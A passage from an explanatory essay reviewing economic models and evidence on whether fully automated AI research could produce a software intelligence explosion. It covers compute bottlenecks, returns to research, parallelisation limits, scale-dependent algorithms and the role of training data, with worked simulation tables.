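Both estimates assume that each company picks the cheapest mix of people and compute for the research it wants to do. One commenter doubted this. He guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would make progress 1.5 times as fast, while doubling its chips would make it only 1.18 times as fast. With those returns, a company should spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. He believed that Anthropic spent only about 0.28 times as much, which is off by a factor of nine. Whitfill replied that, by the best figures he had, OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which narrows the gap to a factor of about 3.5. The assumption could still hold, because the returns are guesses and may be wrong.

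Companies might not choose the cheapest mix of labour and compute. They may buy chips to serve customers, or stockpile them for when AI can do the research. Some get compute through partnerships, such as Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic, and may not pay market prices. The study also estimates most pay from salaries, although employees receive much of their pay in shares, which have risen enormously in value.

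Rapid growth also distorts the estimate. The model assumes that a company with ten times the budget buys ten times as much of every input, but in practice it can rent chips faster than it can hire and train good researchers, so a sudden increase in funding goes mainly into compute. Compute per employee then rises for a reason unrelated to the price of compute, and the baseline counts the rise as substitution. Whitfill accepted that slow hiring would bias the estimate and suggested controlling for the previous size of the workforce.

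Compute prices fell over the same years in which budgets and training runs grew, so the 27 observations carry much less information than 27 independent ones would. Erdil and colleagues had the same problem with the American productivity data. The standard errors are also hard to trust, because the method used to calculate them works poorly with only four companies.

If better tools make researchers more productive, their pay may rise while each of them uses more compute. The data will then look like substitution even though neither change caused the other. To deal with this, Whitfill and Wu used only the part of the price ratio that they could predict from general wages for skilled workers in each company's area. The estimates barely changed. But most of the movement in the ratio came from the falling price of compute, which local wages do not affect. Local wages probably predict the ratio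 so well because both follow a trend over time, and the method should have removed shared trends.

The study also treats all labour as alike. Davidson had made the same objection to the manufacturing estimates, and Whitfill agreed when a commenter raised it about this study. Companies cannot buy much extra speed or ability at present, so their spending cannot show whether faster or more able labour would replace compute. Whitfill also thought that σ might change as the industry grows. If it starts above 1 and later falls below 1, software progress could accelerate for a while and then slow down.

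### How the authors and others read it

In the forum version, Whitfill and Wu concluded that compute could be a major bottleneck in an intelligence explosion, but said the analysis had too many problems to change their views much. In August they concluded only that the answer depends heavily on how AI research works, in particular on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. They planned to measure σ more directly with randomised trials.

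The two estimates are so far apart that σ is no less uncertain than it was when Davidson and Epoch's researchers relied on data from manufacturing. Later economic models therefore cite the study for the possibility that experiment compute limits progress if it is a strong complement to AI capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues do this, as does *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which leaves a full account of compute's roles in research to future work.

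## August 2025: how fast and how far it could go

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper for Forethought, Davidson and Tom Houlden asked how much progress would follow the full automation of AI research, and how quickly. They estimated about a 60% chance that better software alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

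A year of AI progress here means a year at the recent pace, which Davidson and Houlden assume came half from growing compute and half from better software. With compute fixed, software would therefore have to improve six times as fast as it recently has to produce three years of progress in one. Their scenario also assumes that the company never pauses to check that its systems are safe or to let its staff catch up. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers.

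### Four uncertain inputs

Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations, each with values drawn at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

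The initial speed-up is the jump in the pace of progress on the day AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden model full automation as replacing every human researcher with 30 AI systems that are equally able and think 30 times as fast. In surveys, AI researchers directly estimated that abundant labour would speed up progress about 10 times. Multiplying their estimates for separate sources of speed-up gave 28 times. A third method, based on how much researchers thought having less compute would slow them down, gave 21 times.

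A simple formula gave a 15-fold speed-up in progress. It weights labour and experiment compute equally, so researchers who think 30 times as fast speed up progress by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies this by only 30^0.3, or 2.8, because they duplicate each other's work. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, lower than all four estimates, because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

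The simulation accounts for fixed experiment compute with the same formula from Davidson's April note, setting σ to 1, the case in which the pace has no ceiling. The input p reflects both the smaller gains from adding labour when compute is fixed and the duplication of work among parallel researchers. At the median p of 0.3, doubling the workforce makes progress 23% faster. Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence on how much work parallel researchers duplicate.

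With σ at the manufacturing estimate of 0.7 instead of 1, progress could be at most about five times as fast as it is now, which would rule out the outcome that Davidson and Houlden consider 60% likely.

The median r of 1.2 comes from Davidson's chain of corrections to the computer vision estimate.

### One run by hand

Each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r−1)) times as long as the one before. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software has recently doubled every three months. This is faster than the usual figures for training efficiency because the estimate uses Eth and Davidson's unit, which also counts gains in capability. If the initial speed-up is 8, the first doubling after full automation takes a little over 11 days.

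Four software doublings a year accounted for half of recent progress, so a full year of AI progress equals eight doublings. The median distance to the limits, 11 years, is then 88 doublings. In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit, so it loses 1.2/88, or about 0.014, each time. After the first doubling, r is 1.186, and the second takes 97% as long as the first. Repeating this step gives the following run, with all four inputs at their medians:

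| AI progress so far | Software doublings | r | Length of next doubling | Time since full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.20 | 11 days | 0 |
| 1 year | 8 | 1.09 | 9 days | 2.7 months |
| 2 years | 16 | 0.98 | 9 days | 5.1 months |
| 3 years | 24 | 0.87 | 10 days | 7.5 months |
| 4 years | 32 | 0.76 | 15 days | 10.7 months |
| 5 years | 40 | 0.65 | 31 days | 16 months |

The first 12 months produce 4.3 years of progress. Software progress starts at 8 times its recent pace, peaks at about 10 times after five months, then slows. If it had stayed at 8 times, the total would have been 4.0 years. In this run, the feedback loop at the center of the debate adds only a few months of progress in the first year, and nearly all the rest comes from the initial speed-up.

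### What drives the spread

Changing one input at a time and leaving the others at their medians gives these totals for the first 12 months:

| Input | Progress at the low value | Progress at the high value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up (2 or 32) | 1.1 years | 6.5 years |
| r (0.4 or 3.6) | 0.9 years | 10.9 years |
| Distance to limits (6 or 16 years) | 3.2 years | 5.1 years |
| p (0.15 or 0.6) | 4.2 years | 4.4 years |

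The value of r has the largest effect. If r is 3.6, software passes ten years of progress in under three months and then reaches the limit. If r is 0.4, each doubling takes more than a third longer than the last, and the initial speed-up soon fades. Equal weights can imply a larger correction for constant experiment compute. With that correction, the median r would be about 0.8, and the first year would bring 2.1 years of progress instead of 4.3.

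High and low values of r largely cancel out in the headline figures. If the pace stayed constant after full automation, three years of progress in one year would require an initial speed-up of at least 6, and about 60% of the assumed range lies above that. The full simulation gives 57%. The headline estimate of about 60% therefore mostly reflects how likely Davidson and Houlden think an initial speed-up of at least sixfold is. Someone who doubts the feedback loop but accepts the initial speed-up should give nearly the same answer.

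The loop matters more for short bursts of progress. Davidson and Houlden give about a 40% chance that three years of progress happen in four months, and about a 10% chance that ten years do. At a constant pace, the first would need an 18-fold speed-up, which has a probability of about 20%, and the second would need a 60-fold speed-up, which is outside their range. So these figures depend heavily on r being well above 1.

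Three years of progress separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and six years would increase effective compute about a millionfold. Davidson and Houlden, using a guess by Ryan Greenblatt, suggest that this could turn 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts, thinking 30 times as fast as people, into 30 million much more capable ones thinking 120 times as fast. They reached the same broad conclusion in two variations, one in which each new model needs retraining and one in which automation arrives gradually.

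### How far software is from its limits

The distance to the limits determines how long an explosion can last. In four in ten simulations, the limits are less than ten years of progress away, which rules out the more extreme outcome in those runs whatever the other inputs are.

Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance in two steps. The first compares AI training with human learning. They assume the brain does about 10^15 calculations a second, or 10^24 over 30 years. If the first AI systems able to automate AI research take 10^28 calculations to train, human learning is 10,000 times as efficient. Because both numbers are uncertain, they use a range from 100 to a million.

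The second step is to guess how far learning could improve beyond the human level:

| Source of improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| Much more data than a person takes in | 10–100,000 |
| Spending more of the time on relevant material | 3–10 |
| Better teaching material | 3–300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3–10 |
| Better learning algorithms than evolution found | 3–30 |
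| Better coordination between copies | 3–10 |

Multiplying these factors gives a range from about 10^4 to 10^14. Davidson and Houlden thought the upper end was too high and might count some gains twice, so they lowered it to 10^10. Combining the two steps, they estimate that software could improve by a factor of 10^6 to 10^16 after full automation. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this as 6 to 16 years of AI progress.

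The largest item in the table is also one of the weakest. It applies a rule from language models, about 20 pieces of training data for each parameter (adjustable number) in the model, to a brain with 10^14 synapses. Davidson and Houlden count each second of life as one piece of data, so by that rule the brain appears to have far too little. But a second of sight and sound may contain much more information than a word fragment, and, as they acknowledge, the best ratio for a brain could be completely different. The comparison also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before any learning began. If many human abilities depend on that inheritance, an AI system that has to acquire it from data may never learn as efficiently as a person does in a lifetime.

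Little historical evidence supports gains of this size. The largest that Davidson and Houlden found was a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2. Even their lowest estimate of the possible gain is ten thousand times larger. They call the distance to the limits a massive remaining uncertainty.

Other modellers have chosen very different limits. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, note that GATE, an economic model from Epoch, allows software to become at most 10,000 times as efficient as it was when Epoch released the model, while Davidson's 2023 model allowed a factor of 10^12. They consider the lower figure far too low. By Davidson and Houlden's conversion, a factor of 10,000 equals four years of AI progress, and developers would make some of that progress before full automation. Under that limit, ten years of progress in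 one year would be impossible, and even three years of progress might be.

An explosion could also stop well before reaching the limits. Ord points out that the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible use of the same chips, and that weaknesses in the AI system that started a loop may cause it to stall. Training data may also lack what a system needs to learn some skills. Even unlimited effective compute might not help much in fields without a clear way to check answers, since much recent progress has come from training on problems with checkable answers.

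### Choosing better experiments

Kokotajlo and Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, had published a forecast of faster progress in April 2025 to support *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company automates AI research. They estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each of several milestones to the next without help from AI or more training compute. They then divided that time by the speed-up they expected from AI.

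| Milestone | Speed-up | Human research time to the next milestone | Forecast time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as good as the best human coder | 5 times | 4 years | 0.3 years |
| AI as good as the best human AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| AI far better than any human AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| AI far better than any human at every cognitive task | 2,000 times | – | – |

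In the second step, for example, the speed-up rises from 25-fold to 250-fold. Its effective average is about 64-fold, which reduces 19 years of human research to under four months. The median forecast for the full sequence is about a year, but the 80% interval for the second step alone runs from two weeks to 56 years.

In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median guess that they would work at 60% of their normal pace with a tenth of the compute for experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for research on the most advanced models, and extrapolated to 22% with a thirtieth of the compute. A researcher who thinks 30 times as fast has a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of thought, so progress speeds up by about 30 × 0.22, or 7 times. They then adjusted for extra copies, higher ability and the loss of diversity among near-identical systems, which raised the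 estimated speedup to about 26 times.

With experiments in short supply, more copies and faster thinking would soon stop helping much, so nearly all the later acceleration has to come from better research taste. In a survey of researchers, the median guess was that a company would progress 3.25 times as fast if everyone's taste matched its best employee's rather than its median employee's. The third milestone is two of these median-to-best gaps above the best human, which multiplies the speed-up by 3.25 squared, or about 10, and takes it from 25 to 250.

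If taste can improve that much, fixed experiment compute is a much smaller obstacle, because each experiment yields more information. But the figure of 3.25 comes from the same eight people whose guesses Davidson cited in April, and it describes differences between humans. Kokotajlo and Lifland think AI could eventually choose experiments at least a thousand times as well as the best people, arguing that humans are unlikely to be near the limit. That makes some further improvement plausible but does not show that a thousandfold improvement is possible.

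Kokotajlo and Lifland also think Davidson's r is too low. Most estimates of software progress measure how much less compute a new algorithm needs to match an old result. They would rather measure how much more compute the old algorithm would need to match the new result, and they suspect that for some abilities no amount would be enough. Davidson doubled r to allow for new capabilities, but they think this is not enough, and their own median for r is about 4. The median forecast behind *AI 2027* is faster than about 80% of Davidson and Houlden's simulations, by Davidson and Houlden's rough conversion.

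In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced that forecast with a more cautious one. The model includes experiment compute as an input, so automating more coding helps less and less as experiments become scarce. In this model, whether progress can accelerate without more compute depends mainly on whether research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

With Lifland's median settings, if taste were the only thing improving after full automation, each doubling of the speed-up would take 20% longer than the last. In the earlier model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. In the simple equation with λ set to 1, these figures correspond to an r of about 0.8 and about 2, respectively. The change came mostly from a lower estimate of how quickly taste improves, which the AI Futures Project based on how fast past AI systems had moved through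 the human range on various measures. The doublings still get shorter in 38% of the simulations.

Lifland's overall forecast is less pessimistic because compute keeps growing in the new model and he also allows for automated chip production. He gives AI a 30% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60% chance of doing so in under three years. Kokotajlo trusts the model more for the date when coding is automated than for the speed of an explosion. He thinks the choice of model currently matters more than evidence about any single input.

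### Rounds that cannot get any shorter

Davidson and Houlden's main formula allows implausibly short doubling times. With r at 3.6 and the other inputs at their medians, the fastest software doubling takes about 20 minutes. Few useful experiments on large models could finish in that time, let alone a training run.

Ord distinguishes the doubling time from the generation time, which is the length of one round of the loop. The doubling time can shrink because each round brings a larger gain or because the rounds get shorter, but only shorter rounds can take capability to infinity by a finite date. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity by a finite date exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity.

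Suppose the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The total time grows without limit, so capability never becomes infinite, no matter how large the gains are. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years, and even a fixed gain per round is enough to make capability infinite by then.

Ord thinks generation times almost certainly have a minimum. Improving scaffolding can take seconds, though Ord, like Davidson, expects the gains from it to run out. Improving pretraining takes months, and developing a replacement for the machines that make advanced chips could take decades. He considers it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over from people, level off at a fast exponential rate, and then slow down near a ceiling.

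The run with median inputs already looks much like this, since its pace stays at 8 to 10 times the recent pace for more than half a year. A minimum generation time therefore weakens the 60% estimate only slightly. It gives more reason to doubt the runs that fit ten years of progress into a few months. Ord suggests governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

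### How many researchers can work at once

Davidson and Houlden assume that each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same percentage, however large the workforce is. In the run with median inputs, software doubles about 34 times in the first year, which by their definition equals multiplying the number of AI researchers by more than ten billion. Some of that gain would come from more capable systems, but the simulation uses the same value of p throughout.

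Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this assumption is implausible. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. With today's tools, no number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. At any given time, only a limited number of researchers can usefully work in parallel. Better tools can raise that limit. For example, an accurate simulator would let the engineers test many changes at the same time.

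AI research has limits of the same kind. More chips allow more experiments to run side by side, but some calculations in each experiment have to wait for earlier ones. A million AI researchers also need different things to work on and some way to combine their results. Trammell, like Eth and Davidson, expects them to coordinate much better than people. The number of researchers who can usefully work at once could therefore jump sharply when AI takes over the research, but it would still have a limit.

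The outcome depends on how fast that limit rises. If it keeps up with the number of artificial researchers, the usual condition on r still decides whether there is an explosion. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology, progress still accelerates, but less quickly. If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation makes progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. An r above 1 is therefore necessary for an explosion in Trammell's model but no longer sufficient.

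The limit applies to the number of researchers, not their ability, so better research taste could still speed up progress. Trammell still expects automation to produce an explosion, but says that almost nobody has studied how quickly the limit rises. He proposes giving progressively larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show whether the point at which extra agents stop helping can be raised, and how much work that takes.

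## 2025 to 2026: did past software gains depend on growing hardware?

The published values of r for AI come from years when training compute was growing fast, by four- to fivefold a year since 2010 according to Cunningham and colleagues. Researchers cannot observe the level of software directly, so they usually credit software with whatever gains in model capability the added compute does not explain. If part of those gains came only because training runs were getting bigger, a company with a fixed stock of chips could not count on that part, and the published values of r are too high.

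Suppose research input and measured efficiency both triple every year, so r is 1. If half of the doublings in efficiency depended on larger training runs, software would improve only 1.7-fold a year on fixed hardware, and r would be 0.5. It is hard to tell from the historical record whether past gains depended on larger training runs in this way, because compute, research effort and efficiency all rose together.

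Even if researchers already have a better algorithm, it is unclear how much it helps without a larger training run. This differs from the earlier objection about near-frontier experiments, which concerned the compute needed to discover the algorithm.

### Which advances need scale?

In May 2025, Josephson described a University of Chicago XLab study he had carried out with Spencer Guo, Teddy Foley, Jack Sanderson and Anqi Qu. They traced how the designs of several families of language models, including GPT, BERT, LLaMA and DeepSeek, had changed since about 2017. They compared successive models within a family because these probably had similar training data.

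The team called an advance compute-independent if it helped small models and kept helping larger ones, and compute-dependent if it did little for small models, or even harmed them, and paid off only with a lot of compute. The team put layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, in the first group because it sped up the much smaller networks of 2016 and developers still use it. They put multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, in the second group. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem, and its value became clear only as models grew.

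The team then tried some of the advances on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, about a ninth of the full size. They measured how much more compute the model would need to predict text equally well without each one. Together, layer normalisation, a newer way of encoding word order and a faster method of computing attention improved the model as much as using 3.5 times the compute. For the transformer itself, Josephson cited gains of 10- to 50-fold at large scale. He concluded that compute-dependent advances account for the vast majority of the historical gain, "perhaps ~99%", and that a software explosion would therefore be harder to achieve than it might seem.

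Those figures do not add up to 99%. If the gains multiply, a 50-fold gain from the transformer and a 3.5-fold gain from the rest give a total gain of 175-fold, and the transformer accounts for about three quarters of the doublings. The team also sorted the advances largely by their history, without testing them at several sizes, so it did not directly observe any benefit growing with scale.

Davidson argued that researchers might extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company now takes dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which is probably enough to spot a promising compute-dependent idea without constantly running experiments at the largest scale. That would explain why companies with a lot of compute keep their lead. But a company that stopped buying chips would still have the hundreds of chips it already owned, so the reply gives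 little reason to think its discoveries would stop.

### A gap that widens with compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of scale directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from Epoch's 2024 estimate that the training efficiency of language models rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the sources of that gain.

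They first took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time. A better arrangement of the normalisation step helped most, equivalent to using 1.87 times as much compute. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network during training, was equivalent to 1.67 times as much compute, and a newer way of encoding word order to 1.44 times as much. Different schedules for the size of the optimiser's adjustments changed efficiency by less than 5%.

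The gains from separate improvements overlapped heavily. If the effects of four improvements made since 2017 had multiplied, together they would have been worth 3.55 times as much compute, but the measured figure was 1.33. For all the changes since the LSTM, the standard type of language model before the transformer, multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. Eth and Davidson had multiplied gains from training by gains from prompting, fine-tuning and scaffolding. Nobody has shown that those gains overlap in the same way, but this result is a reason to check.

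Adding published estimates for three things the team could not test well (mixture-of-experts designs, better data, and better ways of splitting text into tokens) raised the total to about 76-fold, but still left a factor of 290 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues propose scale-dependent improvement as the explanation, meaning an algorithmic change whose benefit grows with the amount of training compute. They trained LSTMs of up to 20 million parameters and transformers of up to 29 million, and fitted a curve to each. Ten times as much compute removes about 19% of a transformer's avoidable error in predicting text and about 14% of an LSTM's. An LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute to match a weak transformer and 29 times as much to match a better one. At the scale of 2017's models, it needs about 77 times as much. The curves for the modern transformer and one with 2017 components were nearly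 parallel, so the later components provide about the same benefit at any scale.

The other scale-dependent improvement was a correction to the rule for dividing a growing compute budget between a larger model and more training data. The rule Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 put too much of the budget into the model, and Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it in 2022 with their Chinchilla model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a formula for the gain from this correction, which is negligible for a training run of 10^19 calculations, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 (the paper's figure for a notable model of 2023), and about sevenfold at 10^23. These figures assume that developers followed the first rule and then the second, which is unclear for many models.

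Extrapolated to 2023, the total software gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. It is the product of a 352-fold gain from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6-fold from everything else. The first two gains depend on scale and account for 88% of the doublings. For a model trained with only 10^16 calculations, the gain over the same period may have been as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give in ten years.

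There is good evidence that the two curves have different slopes for small models. The size of the gap in 2023 is much less certain, because the paper extrapolates to a training run tens of thousands of times as large as any in the experiment. If the difference between the slopes were 25% smaller, the total would be 485-fold, and if it were 25% larger, the total would be 35,860-fold. The LSTM might also have done better with more tuning, since developers spent years learning how to scale transformers and nobody has made the same effort for LSTMs.

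The experiments also bear on whether researchers need a lot of compute to find such improvements. Even in tiny models, the transformer needed only a fraction of the LSTM's compute, so it was compute-independent by XLab's own definition. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer was ahead and that its lead widened, using eight graphics processors for three days. However, they already knew which designs to compare, which the inventors of a new design would not. The mistaken rule of 2020 is better evidence that small experiments can mislead. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models Kaplan and colleagues had trained, and otherwise to errors of method that a careful researcher could have avoided without more chips.

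### What would remain on fixed hardware

The 88% figure is the share of progress that came from scale-dependent methods, but those methods also help when compute stays fixed. If training runs had stopped growing in 2017, the transformer would still have brought its 77-fold gain, and all the software changes together would have brought a gain of roughly 150- to 200-fold. That is a little under two thirds of the doublings in a 3,360-fold gain. At 10^16 calculations, the 20-fold gain is a little over a third of those doublings.

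By this rough calculation, r for fixed hardware would be 0.37 to 0.65 times the usual estimate. Davidson's 2025 correction for hardware scale, a factor of 0.56, falls within that range. In a 2026 article on data bottlenecks, Forethought allowed that progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. This would halve r, which Forethought accepted "could very plausibly block" a software explosion.

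These fractions depend on including 2017, because nearly all the gain that remains on fixed hardware comes from the transformer, invented that year. If training runs had stayed at their 2017 size, later improvements in model design would have produced only about a 2.6-fold gain by 2023, or 17% a year, not counting better data. An average over eleven years is a fair guide to an automated lab's progress only if the lab could find something as good as the transformer about once per decade's worth of ordinary research.

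Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme model to show how much could go wrong. The conventional assumption is that capability is C = A·T, where T is training compute, so that better algorithms always help. Their alternative is

C = min(A, T)·T

Here better algorithms help only while A is below T. The units are arbitrary, so any numbers will do for an example:

| | T | A | C = A·T | C = min(A, T)·T |
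|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 25 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Software improves 4-fold | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Software improves another 100-fold | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Compute then grows 10-fold | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the second model, the 100-fold improvement in software adds nothing. A tenfold increase in compute then raises capability 100-fold, because it also lets developers use algorithms they already had. The usual estimate of software, C divided by T, would show a tenfold improvement in that step, although nobody had invented anything. If research input had tripled over the same period, the estimate of r would be about 2.1, but the true return to research in that step would be zero.

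A software loop in this world could accelerate at first, but it would stop once A reached T. How much progress it brought would depend on how far A was below T at the start, which no one knows how to measure. But in the LSTM and transformer curves, the algorithms' benefit shrinks at small scale without vanishing, which suggests that fixed compute would slow software progress without putting a sharp limit on it.

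The same difficulty makes the growth rate of A depend on the algorithm chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use the same algorithm and increasing amounts of compute. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but relative to ordinary transformers it stays constant at a factor of two. A company with fixed hardware would care about improvement over the system it already has, and a long record of progress relative to LSTMs does not guarantee that kind of improvement.

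### Researchers may have looked where the compute was

Cunningham and colleagues also give a counterargument. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because growing compute made those methods worth finding. With fixed compute, they would have had less reason to look for such methods and no way to confirm that they worked. An AI system told to improve itself on a fixed stock of chips could search for ways to get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this kind of shift directed technical change.

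The evidence for scale-dependence comes from methods that stayed in use in large models, which favours the reply. Researchers would have dropped a trick that helped small models but failed in large ones, so neither XLab nor Gundlach's team would have included it. The evidence therefore reflects what researchers chose to keep while compute was growing, and it may underestimate what they could have achieved without that growth.

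In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI (2026) accepts that undiscovered methods may greatly improve performance at present scales, but doubts that they are easy to find, because nobody has found them yet. The big companies' lack of interest only partly explains this, since many academics have had small budgets and good reason to look. Ho allows that a very large number of automated researchers might find such methods.

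DeepSeek is the closest thing to a test of this question. US export controls restricted the Chinese company's access to the best chips, yet its V3 model performed strongly after a final training run of 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million chip-hours on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A shortage of compute seems to have pushed DeepSeek towards efficiency. But its most effective methods were compute-dependent, according to Josephson, and its training run was still enormous by the standards of a few years earlier. The case shows that researchers can redirect their search towards training that uses less compute, but not that they can keep doing so indefinitely at a fixed scale.

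Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) concludes that scale-dependence can support plausible arguments both for and against a software explosion, depending on the rest of the model. It also calls the finding weak evidence that past algorithmic progress is not a valid guide to future progress.

### Better data instead of better algorithms

DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If software had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. The two designs are not very different, so Ho finds it hard to believe that design changes could explain so large a gain. Scale-dependence may explain part of it, but he thinks better training data explains most of it.

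The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) had argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. He thinks "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the progress that compute does not explain. Meta's Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages. Alibaba's later Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which its developers designed to improve its performance on the tasks that benchmarks measure. Llama 2 is probably better at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't test this. Millidge also points to how much AI companies spend on data. One supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025.

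An experiment from September 2026 supports him. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han trained models with recipes ranging from GPT-2's to the much newer OLMo-2's, and on datasets ranging from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText, from 2019, contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. UltraFineWeb draws on the whole web and uses a trained filter to select the text most likely to improve a model. Most of the gain came from the data, but Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on the models themselves hardly mattered.

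Gundlach and colleagues credit data with a factor of three at most, which seems to contradict this. But they trained all their models on the same web text and measured how well the models predicted more of it, so their experiment could not detect gains from better data. Even if they had varied the data, this test might have missed the gains, since Llama 2 might beat Qwen3 at predicting ordinary web pages. So they could be right about predicting web text while Millidge is right about benchmarks, which are closer to what matters for AI research.

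Some of the apparent gain from data comes from leaving out part of the compute used. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with only 3% of the compute, but the 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability, but it doesn't help a company go beyond its best system, so it should count for less in an estimate of r.

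Ho observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. This fits data progress better than scale-dependence. If better data was the reason, a fixed stock of chips might be a smaller obstacle than the history of the transformer suggests. In that case, an explosion might be possible through better reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Whether the gains continued would then depend on where better data can come from.

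### Data beyond the human level

Most improvements in training data so far have drawn on things people had already made. Developers filtered the web, paid experts to write solutions and turned existing software into training tasks. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering gives a one-off gain, while AI systems could help produce more of the data used in later training. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that developers can easily get from people. To go beyond it, AI systems would have to create better examples than any that exist, partly by thinking for longer, which would use scarce compute.

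Forethought expects the lack of human data to slow an intelligence explosion but not to stop progress from accelerating. Suppose the step from human-level AI to somewhat better AI would otherwise take four months, and the next step, to superintelligence, one month. If every step takes 50% longer, these take six months and six weeks. The second step is still much shorter than the first.

The example works because the handicap is the same at both steps. If the second step took six times as long as before instead of 1.5 times, it would also take six months, and progress would not accelerate. Forethought expects a constant handicap because no step above the ceiling can draw on the human stock. That is true, but creating data could still become harder as systems move further beyond what people can check. In Forethought's favour, setting a hard problem and verifying the answer is often easier than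 solving it, and developers already use such problems to train systems beyond the level of their human examples.

New methods could cause a second delay, which Forethought calls a paradigm tax. AI systems learned how transformers work from an enormous amount of human writing and code. When they invent a replacement, there will be no textbooks or forum discussions about it. Present systems need 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person does, so they might do worse at research using their own inventions than at research using ours. They could end this delay by writing the missing material or developing methods that learn from less data. A reader of the article objected that good judgement in a changing field requires efficient learning from the start, so acceleration may be impossible until AI systems learn about as efficiently as people.

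Forethought is less worried about the quantity of data, because more efficient methods need less data as well as less compute to get the same result, and researchers can use the same dataset in many experiments. Overall, it would be surprised if data problems made a software explosion take more than twice as long. It thinks these problems could delay the automation of AI research itself by more, because there is plenty of code to learn from but little record of how good researchers choose what to work on.

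### From 1.5-fold to 20-fold a year

All of this makes it hard to say how fast software has been improving. Ho collected estimates from Epoch's 2024 and 2025 studies, from Scher, and from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. The table adds the results for small and large models from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Pretraining | 1.5× | – |
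| Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 scale | Pretraining | 2.1× | 1.8–2.6× |
| Epoch, 2024 | Pretraining | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pretraining | 3× | 2–40× |
| Epoch, 2025, main method | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 2–50× |
| Epoch, 2025, direct comparison of models | Mostly pretraining | 10× | 2–400× |
| Epoch, 2025, simple regression | Mostly pretraining | 20× | 7–40× |
| Scher | Mostly pretraining | 20× | 2–200× |
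| Ho's own judgement | All training | 10× | 2–50× |

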